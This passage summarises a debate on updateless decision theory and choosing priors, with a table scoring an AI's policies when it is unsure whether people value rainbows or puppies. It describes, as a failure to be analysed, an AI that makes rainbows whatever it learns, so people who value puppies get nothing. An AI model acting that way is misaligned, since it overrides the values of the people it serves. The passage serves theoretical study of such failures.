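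A commenter objected that an ordinary updateless agent could handle this, because its policy can depend on what it discovers, just as the policy in the umbrella example depends on the sky. Demski answered with a parallel case about values. An AI gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, and it will find out which is true. It can produce rainbows worth 100 if people value rainbows, or puppies worth 90 if they value puppies. In the first column below, each hypothesis counts only what the AI makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. In the second, each hypothesis also counts, with equal weight, what the AI would have made in the other world.

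| AI's policy | only the actual world counts | both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the AI does best by learning what people value. In the second, it makes rainbows no matter what it learns, so people who value puppies get no puppies. Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbors" and thinks a broad prior over possible priors would also contain them.

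Demski then applies the argument to people, arguing that they shouldn't commit to one prior forever because they are also still working out which to use. Demski describes this as uncertainty about which beliefs they *should* endorse, rather than about which beliefs they have. Dai also regards finding the right prior as an unfinished project in philosophy, though not mainly a problem about learning. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them, but leave the details to future work.

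Demski has no precise rule for which questions an agent should update on. Soto asked why it should be safe for an agent to update even on which prior it endorses, since another agent could punish that update as easily as any other. Demski was willing to assume that no agent does this in order to keep the theory clean, as long as its recommendations are still tolerable if one does.
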